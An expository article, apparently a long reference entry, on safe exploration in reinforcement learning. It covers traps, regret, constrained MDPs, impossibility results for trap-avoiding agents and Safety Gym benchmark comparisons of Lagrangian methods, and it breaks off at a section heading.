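# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: learning which actions are unsafe without taking them

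## The problem: an agent learns what is unsafe by acting

Safe exploration is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of those results are harmful or permanent. Researchers look for ways the program can learn which actions are unsafe without taking them. Much of the early work dealt with machines that one bad decision can wreck, such as gas turbines, model helicopters and planetary rovers.

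### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. At each step the agent observes a state, a description of its current situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. This setup is called a Markov decision process. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and the value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows the policy. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest value, which it does not know at the start. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes reinforcement learning algorithms as gradually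 building up information about the best action in each state.

So at every step, the agent can either exploit what it has learned by taking the action that looks best, or explore by taking another action to learn more. A common rule for mixing the two is epsilon-greedy. In the version in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent takes the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε.

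The ε-greedy rule does not take danger into account. Suppose an agent can move in four directions and one of them leads over a cliff. With ε at 0.1, one step in ten is random and a quarter of the random steps go over the edge, so the agent has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step. Over a hundred steps along the cliff, the chance of falling is about 92%. An agent that survived the fall would learn from the low reward to stop choosing that direction on purpose, but it would still sometimes move that way at random.

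More efficient exploration can be more dangerous. The R-max algorithm, which Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) adapted for their experiments in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, plans as if every poorly known move carried a bonus equal to the largest reward in the environment. This helps the agent cover unknown ground efficiently, but it also sends the agent towards the cliff because it has never been there.

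### A rover that does not know its slopes

Moldovan and Abbeel tested their method on simulated Martian terrain, and later papers reused the example. Operators on Earth send commands to a rover such as the Mars Science Laboratory, but the signal is delayed by 16.6 minutes. The rover can travel about 20 metres in that time, so it has to assess the terrain without their help.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, built the example from satellite height data. Each state is a square metre of ground, and the rover can move up, down, left or right. If it tries to climb a slope steeper than 30 degrees, it fails and may suffer damage. They set the safety limit at a more cautious 25 degrees, which over one metre is a rise of about 47 centimetres. The rover does not know the heights beforehand. (Moldovan and Abbeel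 used a limit of 5 degrees, the steepest slope the rover can climb without slipping, so figures from the two papers are not comparable.)

To know that a slope is too steep, the rover needs data about that slope. The direct way to get the data is to drive up it, which causes an accident if the slope is too steep. More generally, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) argue in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that an agent with no model of its environment can learn about unsafe moves only by trial and error, and so will inevitably break its safety constraints.

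Turchetta and colleagues tested several exploration strategies for a rover on a patch of 120 by 70 metres. The rover starts on fairly flat ground, with a hill it cannot climb in one corner and a crater it cannot leave in another. Each run lasted 525 rounds or until the first unsafe action. With one strategy, the rover moved at random, much as epsilon-greedy does, and attempted an unsafe action after exploring part of the patch. With another, it always headed for the place where its estimates were least certain, without checking the slope. It crossed the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe action too.

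### Traps, ergodicity and regret

The crater is a trap, which is a state or set of states from which the agent cannot get back to the rest of the environment. An environment is ergodic if the agent can reach every state from every other. Moldovan and Abbeel informally describe an ergodic environment as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They observe that almost all exploration methods of the time assumed ergodicity as a harmless technicality, and that the assumption fails for most physical systems. For example, a helicopter that has crashed cannot take off again and try a different action.

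"Ergodic" has a related sense in statistics, where the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses this sense, and gives an example in which a trap makes the two averages differ. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The short route takes 10 steps and leads through a crowd, where each trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The long route takes 20 steps and is safe. The short route looks better per trip, averaging about 89 points against 80. But a robot that always takes it completes only about 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a total of about 8,900 points. A robot on the long route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

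Regret expresses the same loss as a running total. It is the reward the best policy would have earned up to a given time, minus the reward the agent earned. In an ergodic environment, an agent can make a serious mistake, recover and then do nearly as well as the best policy, so its regret per step shrinks towards zero. A rover stuck at the bottom of a crater keeps falling behind at a steady rate, whatever it learns there. Theorems that guarantee low regret therefore tend to assume that the environment has no traps.

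An agent can avoid traps without exploring less. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on an area of two kilometres by one, and scored it by how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell. With ordinary exploration, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. When it had to keep a 98% chance of being able to return, it scored 7,680, and when it had to keep only a 70% chance, it scored 35,975. A 100% guarantee was impossible on that terrain. These results come from one simulated terrain, but the reason for them is general, since a rover that gets stuck stops learning.

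An agent that judges safety by its current reward can also miss danger until it is too late to avoid it. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) calls a transition fatal if its reward falls below a safety threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow. The paper tests these ideas on a simplified gas turbine. More fuel produces more power, but also a "humming" in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine, and the controller can change the fuel setting only by 0.05 per step. With fuel at 0.95 and humming at 1, the reward is about 3.6, well above the fatal threshold of −1. But at such high fuel, the humming multiplies before the controller can cut the fuel enough to stop it. Even if the controller cuts fuel at every step, the humming passes 10 on the fifth step and the reward drops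 to about −2, which is fatal.

### What "safe" means while the agent is learning

The usual way to write safety into the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, which keeps the reward and adds a separate safety value with a limit. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give each state s a reward r(s) and a safety value g(s), and ask for the policy that will

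maximise E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ]  subject to  g(sₜ) ≥ h at every step t

E is the expected value, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through, and h is the safety threshold. A state is unsafe if g(s) is below h. Separating reward from safety matters because the two aims conflict. Wachi and Sui note that the safest policy is often to stay put, but a rover that never moves does no science. Their version of the problem is hard because the agent knows neither r nor g when it starts.

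A formula like this doesn't specify when the constraint has to hold. Many methods aim only for a safe final policy. A rover trained that way could drive into a thousand craters during training as long as its final policy avoided them, which would do no harm in a good simulator. Safe exploration is stricter and requires, in the words of Yang and colleagues, that "all intermediate policies must also be safe". They add that this requirement doesn't apply when a high-fidelity simulator or a very large amount of recorded data is available, since the agent can then make its mistakes offline. Such simulators are rare for robots and self-driving cars, and a policy first trained in one still meets unfamiliar situations when it continues learning in the real world.

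Researchers also disagree about how to define the constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations. Returnability is another approach, outside those seven. Most of the literature relevant to exploration is based on three ideas.

One way to define safety is by the agent's ability to return. Moldovan and Abbeel call an exploration policy safe at level δ if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can get back to its starting state with probability at least δ. The agent must have a single return policy that works well enough across all the environments it considers possible. If the way back runs either left or up, with even odds, and a wrong guess is fatal, the agent should not go, even though it knows a way back exists.

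Safety can also be defined as keeping the expected cost within a budget. Every state and action carries a cost, and the expected total, usually discounted, must not exceed a limit ξ. This definition is popular largely because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so existing algorithms need little change. However, it limits only the average cost and doesn't rule out any single disaster. The delivery robot on its short route stays within a budget of 0.01 destroyed robots per trip, but it will probably be destroyed if it makes enough trips. A budget does give some protection over a fixed period, because the probability of ever entering an unsafe state cannot exceed the expected number of visits to unsafe states. To give this protection during learning, a single budget must cover the whole learning period rather than reset for each trip.

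The strictest notion of safety requires g(s) to stay at or above the threshold h at every step, either with certainty or, where measurements are noisy, with high probability. An agent can meet this requirement and still get trapped. In the Martian example, the slope limit applies only to climbing, so a rover can roll down into the crater without breaking the rule and then be unable to leave because every way out is too steep. Turchetta and colleagues ran an explorer that respected the slope limit but ignored whether it could return, and it soon reached a spot with no safe path onwards. They concluded that neither requirement is enough alone. Their method requires each state to meet the threshold and to have a safe path back, a combination that many later papers adopted.

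### What the agent has to know beforehand

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) brought safe exploration to a wider audience by listing it among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its running example was a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers at the time usually programmed safeguards by hand, such as making a robot helicopter override its learned policy whenever it came too near the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this was adequate when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but unlikely to work for an agent that runs a power grid.

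They also thought an agent should often be able to predict danger from very little information. Their example was someone who wants to learn about tigers and asks, "should I buy a tiger, or buy a book about tigers?" A tiny bit of prior knowledge is enough to answer the question. But some is necessary, since a person who knew nothing about tigers or books would have no reason to prefer the book.

The remedies they listed support this, since all but one rely on something the agent did not find out by itself. The agent could learn from an expert's demonstrations, or do most of its exploring in simulation. It could explore freely inside a region where even the worst action does limited harm, like a quadcopter high above the ground. It could restrict itself to actions from which a trusted policy can recover, or ask a person before doing anything risky, although it may have too many questions and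 people may answer too slowly. The remaining suggestion is to change the objective so that rare disasters weigh more heavily. This seems to need no outside knowledge, but an agent can hardly give weight to a disaster it has no idea could happen.

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the problem into a small test. A robot has to cross an island to reach a goal, and it breaks if it enters the water. At every step the agent receives, as side information, its distance in squares from the nearest water. The safety constraint is to keep this distance above zero from the first step of learning onwards. A move changes the distance by at most one, so any move is safe at a distance of two or more, and the agent always gets a warning before it can enter the water. The test therefore shows whether an agent can use knowledge about danger, but doesn't require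 it to find a way to acquire that knowledge.

Wachi and Sui identify two problems for an agent without side information. First, unless it already knows that some states and actions are safe, it cannot justify its first action. A rover placed on unknown ground has no reason to think any neighbouring square is safer than the others. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration "hopeless" in that position. Second, if the safety value has no regularity, meaning that similar or neighbouring states need not have similar values, the agent can infer nothing about places it has not tried. A rover that has crossed a hundred firm, level squares would still have no evidence about the next one.

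To close the gaps, both papers assume that the rover starts on a patch it knows to be safe, and that there is a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the safety value changes with distance. The rover cannot learn either of these from its own trials, because it needs the safe patch before the first trial and the limit applies to places where it has never been.

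## The case that trial cannot be avoided without outside knowledge

To learn which actions are unsafe without taking them, an agent needs a known safe start and a limit on how fast danger changes, or some other knowledge in their place. An argument with two imaginary worlds shows that this is true whatever method the agent uses.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose an agent has two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 1/2. In world one, action B always gives a reward of 1. In world two, B destroys the agent, which then receives a reward of 0 forever. The agent does not know which world it is in, and everything it can observe before trying B is the same in both.

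Let p be the probability that the agent ever tries B. This probability has to be the same in both worlds, because until the agent tries B it has seen the same things and so behaves in the same way. In world one, the best policy is to take B. An agent that tries B discovers this and loses nothing in the long run, while an agent that never tries it loses 1/2 per step. In world two, the best policy is to take A, and an agent that tries B loses 1/2 per step from then on. The expected long-run loss per step is therefore

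(1 − p)/2 in world one, and p/2 in world two

These add up to 1/2, so the larger is at least 1/4. An agent that never tries B is safe in world two but gives up half the available reward in world one. An agent that is certain to try B does perfectly in world one but destroys itself in world two. Trying B with probability 1/2 minimizes the worst case, but the agent still has an even chance of destroying itself in world two.

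Over T steps, then, every agent has a regret of about T/4 or more in at least one of the worlds. Unlike in an ergodic environment, its regret per step never shrinks towards zero. Neither more time nor more computing power helps, since an agent that keeps taking A gets no new evidence about B.

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) contains a version of the example in which the agent has no safe option. Its first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent can neither ignore an untried action nor risk taking it, because the action might lead to paradise or to disaster.

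The loss is permanent because of the trap. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) uses a similar pair of worlds, where the best average reward is 1 in one and 1/2 in the other, but the agent can get back from every state. Any algorithm that keeps its regret below T/4 in the better world must lose some reward to exploration in the other, and the minimum loss grows with the number of states and actions. An agent in an ergodic environment can take that loss and continue, but if B leads to a trap, the agent loses all its future reward.

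### Where outside knowledge comes in

The argument assumes that both worlds are possible and that the agent cannot tell them apart beforehand. If a designer can rule out world two, the agent should try B. If deadly actions carry a warning sign and the agent knows what the sign means, it can look for the sign first. In both cases the agent uses knowledge it did not get by trying B.

Plaut and colleagues sort existing guarantees by the assumption each relies on. Most researchers assume that the agent can recover from every error. Some give the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, and a few let it ask for help. Papers on practical methods also accept that some assumption is needed. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed", because nobody can certify a policy as safe while knowing nothing about how the environment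 behaves. Its method starts from a model good enough to certify at least one safe policy.

The required knowledge can be easy to overlook. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, developed algorithms that learn the best long-run policy even in environments with traps. The algorithms don't need to know the rewards or the probabilities of outcomes, but they do need the transition graph, which lists the states that each action can lead to from each state. A rover with this graph can work out that no path leads out of a crater before going near the crater. Yu and Heidt suggest that an agent could in principle learn the graph by exploring, but a rover that did this might find out about the crater by rolling into it. They also allow for data from a simulator or several separate runs, since a single run may never reach every part of the environment that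 matters.

Even a safe fallback and a limit on how fast danger changes may not be enough. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that receives an input on each of T rounds. It can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to a ready-made policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Committing is good for one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input.

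Liaw and Plaut then suppose that every input lies at distance T from the familiar one. In a good world, the reward for committing is always 1. In a bad world, it is 1 minus L times the distance. Both worlds give the same reward at the familiar input and stay within the limit L, so the agent cannot tell them apart without committing. With L at 0.1 and T at 1,000, a single commitment loses 99 in the bad world, and never committing forgoes 1,000 in the good one. Whatever the agent does, its regret averaged over the two worlds is at least 49.5. With T at 10,000, it is at least 499.5, so regret grows in proportion to T.

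Letting the distance grow with the number of rounds is artificial. When the inputs come from one fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut's cautious algorithm brings regret per round towards zero. It commits only when the input is familiar enough and the evidence so far does not show that committing is harmful. The impossibility result therefore shows that a limit on how fast danger changes is useful near what the agent already knows, but much less useful far from it.

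### Judging the agent from where it stands

Regret may be an unfair way to score an agent in this position. In the two-world problem, one wrong choice adds to the agent's regret forever, even though the agent had no means of getting it right. Hutter raises this point in the later *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* and suggests counting the wrong choice as a single mistake, then comparing the agent's later choices with the best it could do from its current situation.

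*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives two definitions that judge an agent in this way. The agent's history, h, is everything it has done and observed so far. V*(h) is the value of the best possible policy from that point on, and V(h) is the value of the agent's own policy. Values are scaled so that receiving the maximum reward forever is worth 1.

- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap V*(h) − V(h) shrinks to zero over time in every environment of a given class.
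- An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over time shrinks to zero. It can go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a smaller and smaller share of its time.

Both definitions are much easier to satisfy than low regret. At the bottom of the crater, even the best policy earns almost nothing, so the gap is zero and the rover counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this consequence and thought it unavoidable for learning in environments with traps.

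Yet in the two-world problem, this easier standard is the more dangerous one. An agent that never tries B stays 1/2 below the best policy in world one, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. To meet the standard in world one, an agent must try B with probability 1. It behaves the same way in world two, where it is therefore certain to destroy itself. It then counts as optimal, because no policy can do better once the agent is destroyed.

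For some time it was unclear whether any agent could be strongly asymptotically optimal in a very broad class of environments. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy that always takes the same action after a given history can be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable deterministic environment (one that a computer program could generate without randomness), at least when the discount is also computable. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent, Inq, that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all of these environments and in random ones too, as long as it looks only a bounded distance ahead. Inq explores at random moments, so the earlier proof does not apply to it.

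### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

A year later, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a theorem about what happens to such agents when destruction remains possible. The theorem depends on an assumption and a definition.

The No Heaven assumption is that in the true environment, no sequence of actions has a value approaching 1. The agent can receive the maximum reward now and then, even infinitely often, but it cannot reach a point from which it will get nearly the maximum all the time.

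An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting real opportunities to cause it. More exactly, some situation that a computer could recognise must occur infinitely often, and following some computable policy for k steps from that situation must cause the event with probability above a fixed ε. Suppose a rover keeps passing the rim of a crater, and driving straight ahead for five steps would wreck it with probability 2%. Being wrecked is then accessible infinitely often, with k = 5 and ε = 0.01. An event that is not accessible infinitely often "becomes inaccessible".

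Theorem 1 can then be put as follows:

*If the true environment satisfies the No Heaven assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible.*

The theorem covers every event, including harmless ones, but Cohen and colleagues had the agent's destruction in mind. Either something destroys the agent, or the agent ends up with no real opportunity to destroy itself, which they call incapacitation. A person or an autopilot always has some way to cause its own destruction, so losing every such way would mean losing most of its abilities. They admit the word does not suit a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself.

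The proof goes through what they call the Try Everything lemma. Take any computable policy, any recognisable situation that occurs infinitely often, and any number of steps m. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will follow that policy for m steps from that situation infinitely many times. The reasoning is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent follows the policy from that situation nine times and never again. For the rover, the policy might be to drive straight ahead at the rim.
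2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the tenth attempt, and then pays the maximum reward forever. A program could generate it if one could generate the true environment, so it belongs to the class in which the agent has to become optimal.
3. The agent never makes a tenth attempt, so it observes the same things in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
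4. In the imagined environment, completing a tenth attempt leads to a value of 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin.
5. The agent passes up this opportunity infinitely often, so the gap between its value and the best value does not shrink to zero. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the imagined environment, which contradicts the starting point.

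The same reasoning applies to the eleventh attempt and every later one. Cohen and colleagues first prove the lemma for attempts that last one step, then extend it to longer ones. Theorem 1 then follows quickly. If destruction is accessible infinitely often, the agent will make infinitely many attempts, each with a probability above ε of destroying it. Its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.01, this bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000, and it tends to zero as n grows.

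Theorem 2 gives a similar result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. They also destroy themselves unless opportunities to do so stop coming up regularly, where "regularly" means in a share of time steps that stays above zero. So under this theorem, such an agent could still survive if it meets a dangerous rim less and less often.

Earlier papers had noted this danger. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) pointed out that BayesExp, a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, must take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to lose it a great deal of reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) observed that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains "hidden treasure". Cohen and colleagues generalized these remarks into a theorem about every agent that meets the standard.

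They also ran a small experiment on a 10-by-10 grid. Some squares held a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 three times out of four, and others held a trap that gave any agent entering it −30 at every step from then on. They tested Inq, BayesExp and an agent based on Thompson sampling, which picks an environment at random according to how probable it currently seems and acts for a while as if it were the true one. All three explored until they fell into traps. A fourth agent, which left exploration to a mentor that knew where the traps were, did better. The agents used approximations and a planning horizon of only six steps, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but adds little to the proof.

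### A Bayesian agent can stop exploring

An agent doesn't have to aim for asymptotic optimality. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible, and updates these probabilities as it observes more. A Bayes-optimal agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value under its current probabilities, so it explores only when it expects to gain from exploring.

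Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The cautious action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other action gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i, and 1 from step i onwards. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the other action never giving a reward of 1, and a probability of 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible step i, starting from zero. The probability that the other action gives a reward of 1 from the beginning is therefore 1/4. The discount factor is 0.9.

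If the agent never tries the other action, its value is 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries the action once, at step 0. With probability 1/4 the action pays, and the agent can collect 1 forever. With probability 3/4 it gets nothing on that step and 1/2 on every later step, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The total is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

This is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore early on.

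Now suppose the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every i up to 100. The possibility that the action never pays now has a probability of 102/103, which leaves 1/103 for all the later starting points together. Even if a further try would bring a value of 1 in every one of those remaining cases, its total value would be at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

That is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries the action again. The same is true after a failed try at any step from 9 onwards. If the action starts to give reward at step 150, the agent will never find out, and it will get half the reward it could have.

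The Try Everything lemma does not apply to this agent because the agent accepts that it may miss something. Cohen and colleagues think that giving up exploration is reasonable in view of their theorem. AIXI can also give up exploration. It is Hutter's theoretical model of a Bayesian agent that considers all computable environments and gives simpler ones a higher prior probability. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in a different sense, which is that no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's own prior.

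### Safety then depends on the prior

The two-world problem shows how this kind of optimality affects safety. Suppose a Bayesian agent assigns probability q to world one. Trying B and then doing the best it can is worth 1 in world one and 0 in world two, so its expected value is q. Action A is worth 1/2. The agent therefore tries B if q is above 1/2 and never tries it if q is below that. In world two, an agent that starts with q at 0.51 destroys itself, while one that starts with q at 0.49 survives. Nothing the agent observes before trying B can change q, so its survival depends entirely on the initial value of q.

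Leike and Hutter give an extreme example of this dependence. Their "dogmatic" prior assigns high probability to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows one particular policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. The agent can test whether it is in this environment only by deviating. While it follows the policy, this environment and the normal one predict its observations equally well, so this environment never becomes less probable.

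With one setting of this prior, the threat has a probability of about 91%, and any deviation has an expected value of at most 0.091. An agent that expects more than 0.1 from the policy will therefore stick to it, even if another action would actually give a reward of 1 forever. The construction works for every computable policy, so it can make an agent very safe, or it can make one follow a dangerous policy for as long as the expected reward stays high enough. We therefore can't judge whether a Bayes-optimal agent is safe without knowing its prior.

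*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding Thompson sampling, which makes the agent explore more, can restore asymptotic optimality when AIXI has a bad prior. But the theorems of Cohen and colleagues also cover Thompson sampling. It corrects a mistaken belief that an action is dangerous by making the agent try the action, which is fatal if the belief was right.

### Objections and replies

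The Try Everything lemma depends on some very odd environments, such as one where the tenth drive over a crater's rim unlocks perfect reward forever. In a forum discussion of an early version of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a commenter objected that an agent that can do well in every possible universe must allow for the laws of physics changing tomorrow. The commenter argued that people know this won't happen, so they can do well without exploring so exhaustively. A coauthor replied that people are only "pretty sure" of it, and that more realistic uncertainty still forces a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

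The objection weakens the theorem as a guide to practical systems. An agent that assumes the tenth attempt will go like the first nine has no reason to keep repeating the action, and most engineers would gladly build in that assumption. But the assumption is outside knowledge, and it does not help with an action the agent has never tried. The two-world argument better supports the claim that some outside knowledge is necessary, because it needs only one untried action and two unremarkable possibilities, and does not require the agent to succeed in every computable environment. The theorem shows in addition that lowering the standard from low regret to asymptotic optimality does not make exploration any safer.

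Another objection is that the bound of 1/4 is a worst case, while real agents face some worlds more often than others. If B is deadly in only one world in a thousand, an agent that always tries it loses 0.0005 per step on average, and one that never tries it loses 0.4995. Trying B is better if only average reward matters. But that choice depends on knowing that the figure is one in a thousand, which an agent that has never tried B cannot have learned by itself. The average can also be the wrong measure if the rare loss is a person's life.

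A commenter in the same forum discussion asked why the paper did not just recommend Bayes-optimality. The author answered that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior, so the recommendation would not settle how much the agent should explore. A Bayes-optimal agent strikes a less extreme balance between learning and staying safe, but nothing guarantees that the balance is right.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) respond in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* by choosing the prior deliberately. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. Suppose it expects 0.9 from its usual behaviour, and a new plan might bring either 1 or −99 (so L is 99). The plan is worth trying only if the chance of the bad result is below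 one in a thousand.

This makes the agent cautious but doesn't identify which unfamiliar actions are harmless. Without help in world one, the agent could avoid B forever and lose half the available reward. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore have trusted mentors do the exploring, and state that in fully general environments an agent "cannot guarantee safety on its own".

The argument also depends on the agent having only one life. A second agent that saw what happened when the first one tried B would know which world it was in, and could then act perfectly. Designers who can reset an agent after a disaster, or accept losing some copies of it, are therefore much better off, because in some settings an agent can find all the unsafe actions in a finite number of trials.

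## The case for accepting a limited number of unsafe trials

The two-world argument is less serious for an agent that can survive its mistakes, because the agent bears the harm of trying the unknown action only once. Many real harms are survivable, such as a scraped bumper on a car in training or worn joints on a robot arm that moves roughly. On this view, the agent will do some harm while it learns, and the aim is to measure that harm and keep it below a limit.

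Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its standard approach to safe exploration. They expected training to move from simulators to the real world, because simulators are poor at modeling things such as how people react to machines.

### A fine that rises until the agent obeys

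In this kind of constrained Markov decision process, the designer sets a budget for the agent's total cost. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training. If trips pay well enough, the car earns the most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

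Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons against a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour. First, nobody can tell in advance which penalty will produce a given level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does not account for how safe the agent has to be during training, even when it leads to a safe policy in the end. Achiam adds that a separate cost function should carry over to new tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. He is less keen on defining safety as the ability to return to an earlier state, because that rules out good irreversible actions, such as welding two parts together, as well as bad ones.

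The adjustable fine is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, and algorithms that use one are called Lagrangian methods. They alternate between two steps. The agent first changes its policy to increase

return − λ × (C − d)

where the return is the total reward in an episode, C is the total cost and d is the budget. The algorithm then updates the fine:

new λ = λ + η × (C − d), or 0 if that is negative

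The step size η sets how fast the fine changes. Suppose the budget is 25, the step size is 0.02 and the fine starts at 0.5. The car can drive recklessly, for a return of 30 and a cost of 40, or carefully, for a return of 13 and a cost of 20. Reckless driving scores 30 − 0.5 × 15 = 22.5 and careful driving scores 13 + 0.5 × 5 = 15.5, so the car drives recklessly. This is 15 over budget, so the fine rises by 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, to 0.8. Reckless driving still scores higher, at 18 to 17, so the fine rises again, to 1.1. Careful driving now scores higher, at 18.5 to 13.5.

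Careful driving costs 5 less than the budget, so the fine drops by 0.1 per update until it is back at 0.8, where the car becomes reckless again. From then on, the car drives recklessly in one round out of four. Its average cost is (40 + 20 + 20 + 20)/4 = 25, which is exactly the budget, even though every reckless round exceeds it by 15.

Real policies change more gradually, but Lagrangian methods oscillate in practice too. Achiam explains this using control engineering. The fine is a running total of past excesses, so it keeps rising while the cost is over budget and peaks only after the cost has come down. He adds one term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing, so that the fine reacts sooner.

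### What Safety Gym measured

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, gave researchers a common test for these methods. A simulated robot (a Point that can turn and drive, a Car with two driven wheels, or a four-legged Doggo) must reach a series of goals, press highlighted buttons or push a box to a target while trying to avoid marked danger areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each step with any unsafe contact counts as one violation. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and has a new layout, so the robot can't memorise a safe route.

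Earlier studies often compared methods by their cost curves and preferred those with fewer spikes. Ray and colleagues also measured the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. Every unsafe step counts toward this average, so an agent cannot erase a bad start by becoming safe later. Achiam names two weaknesses of the measure. A run with large swings in cost can score the same as a steady one, and a very long run can dilute its early harm.

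The budget was 25 unsafe steps per episode, or a cost rate of 0.025. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, so a robot that averaged exactly that rate would have spent 250,000 steps in unsafe contact.

The study compared two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both. It also included Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which makes small policy changes and checks each one against an estimate of its cost. The table gives averages over the 18 constrained environments, with plain PPO set to 1.

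| Algorithm | Reward | Excess over budget at the end | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods cut harm during training by about three quarters and ended close to the budget, but they lost most of the reward. PPO-Lagrangian earned no reward with the Doggo robot, which makes its low cost less impressive. TRPO-Lagrangian did much better with the simple Point robot, where it kept 57% of PPO's reward at 27% of PPO's cost rate. CPO is theoretically guaranteed to stay near the budget at every update, but it exceeded the budget in nearly every environment. Achiam, who helped invent CPO, attributed this to errors in its cost estimates. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because each environment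 had three runs and the settings were tuned by hand.

Achiam also pointed out that none of the algorithms in the table reuses old experience, so they "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". He thought agents with a memory or a model of their environment were more promising.

### Keeping the total down

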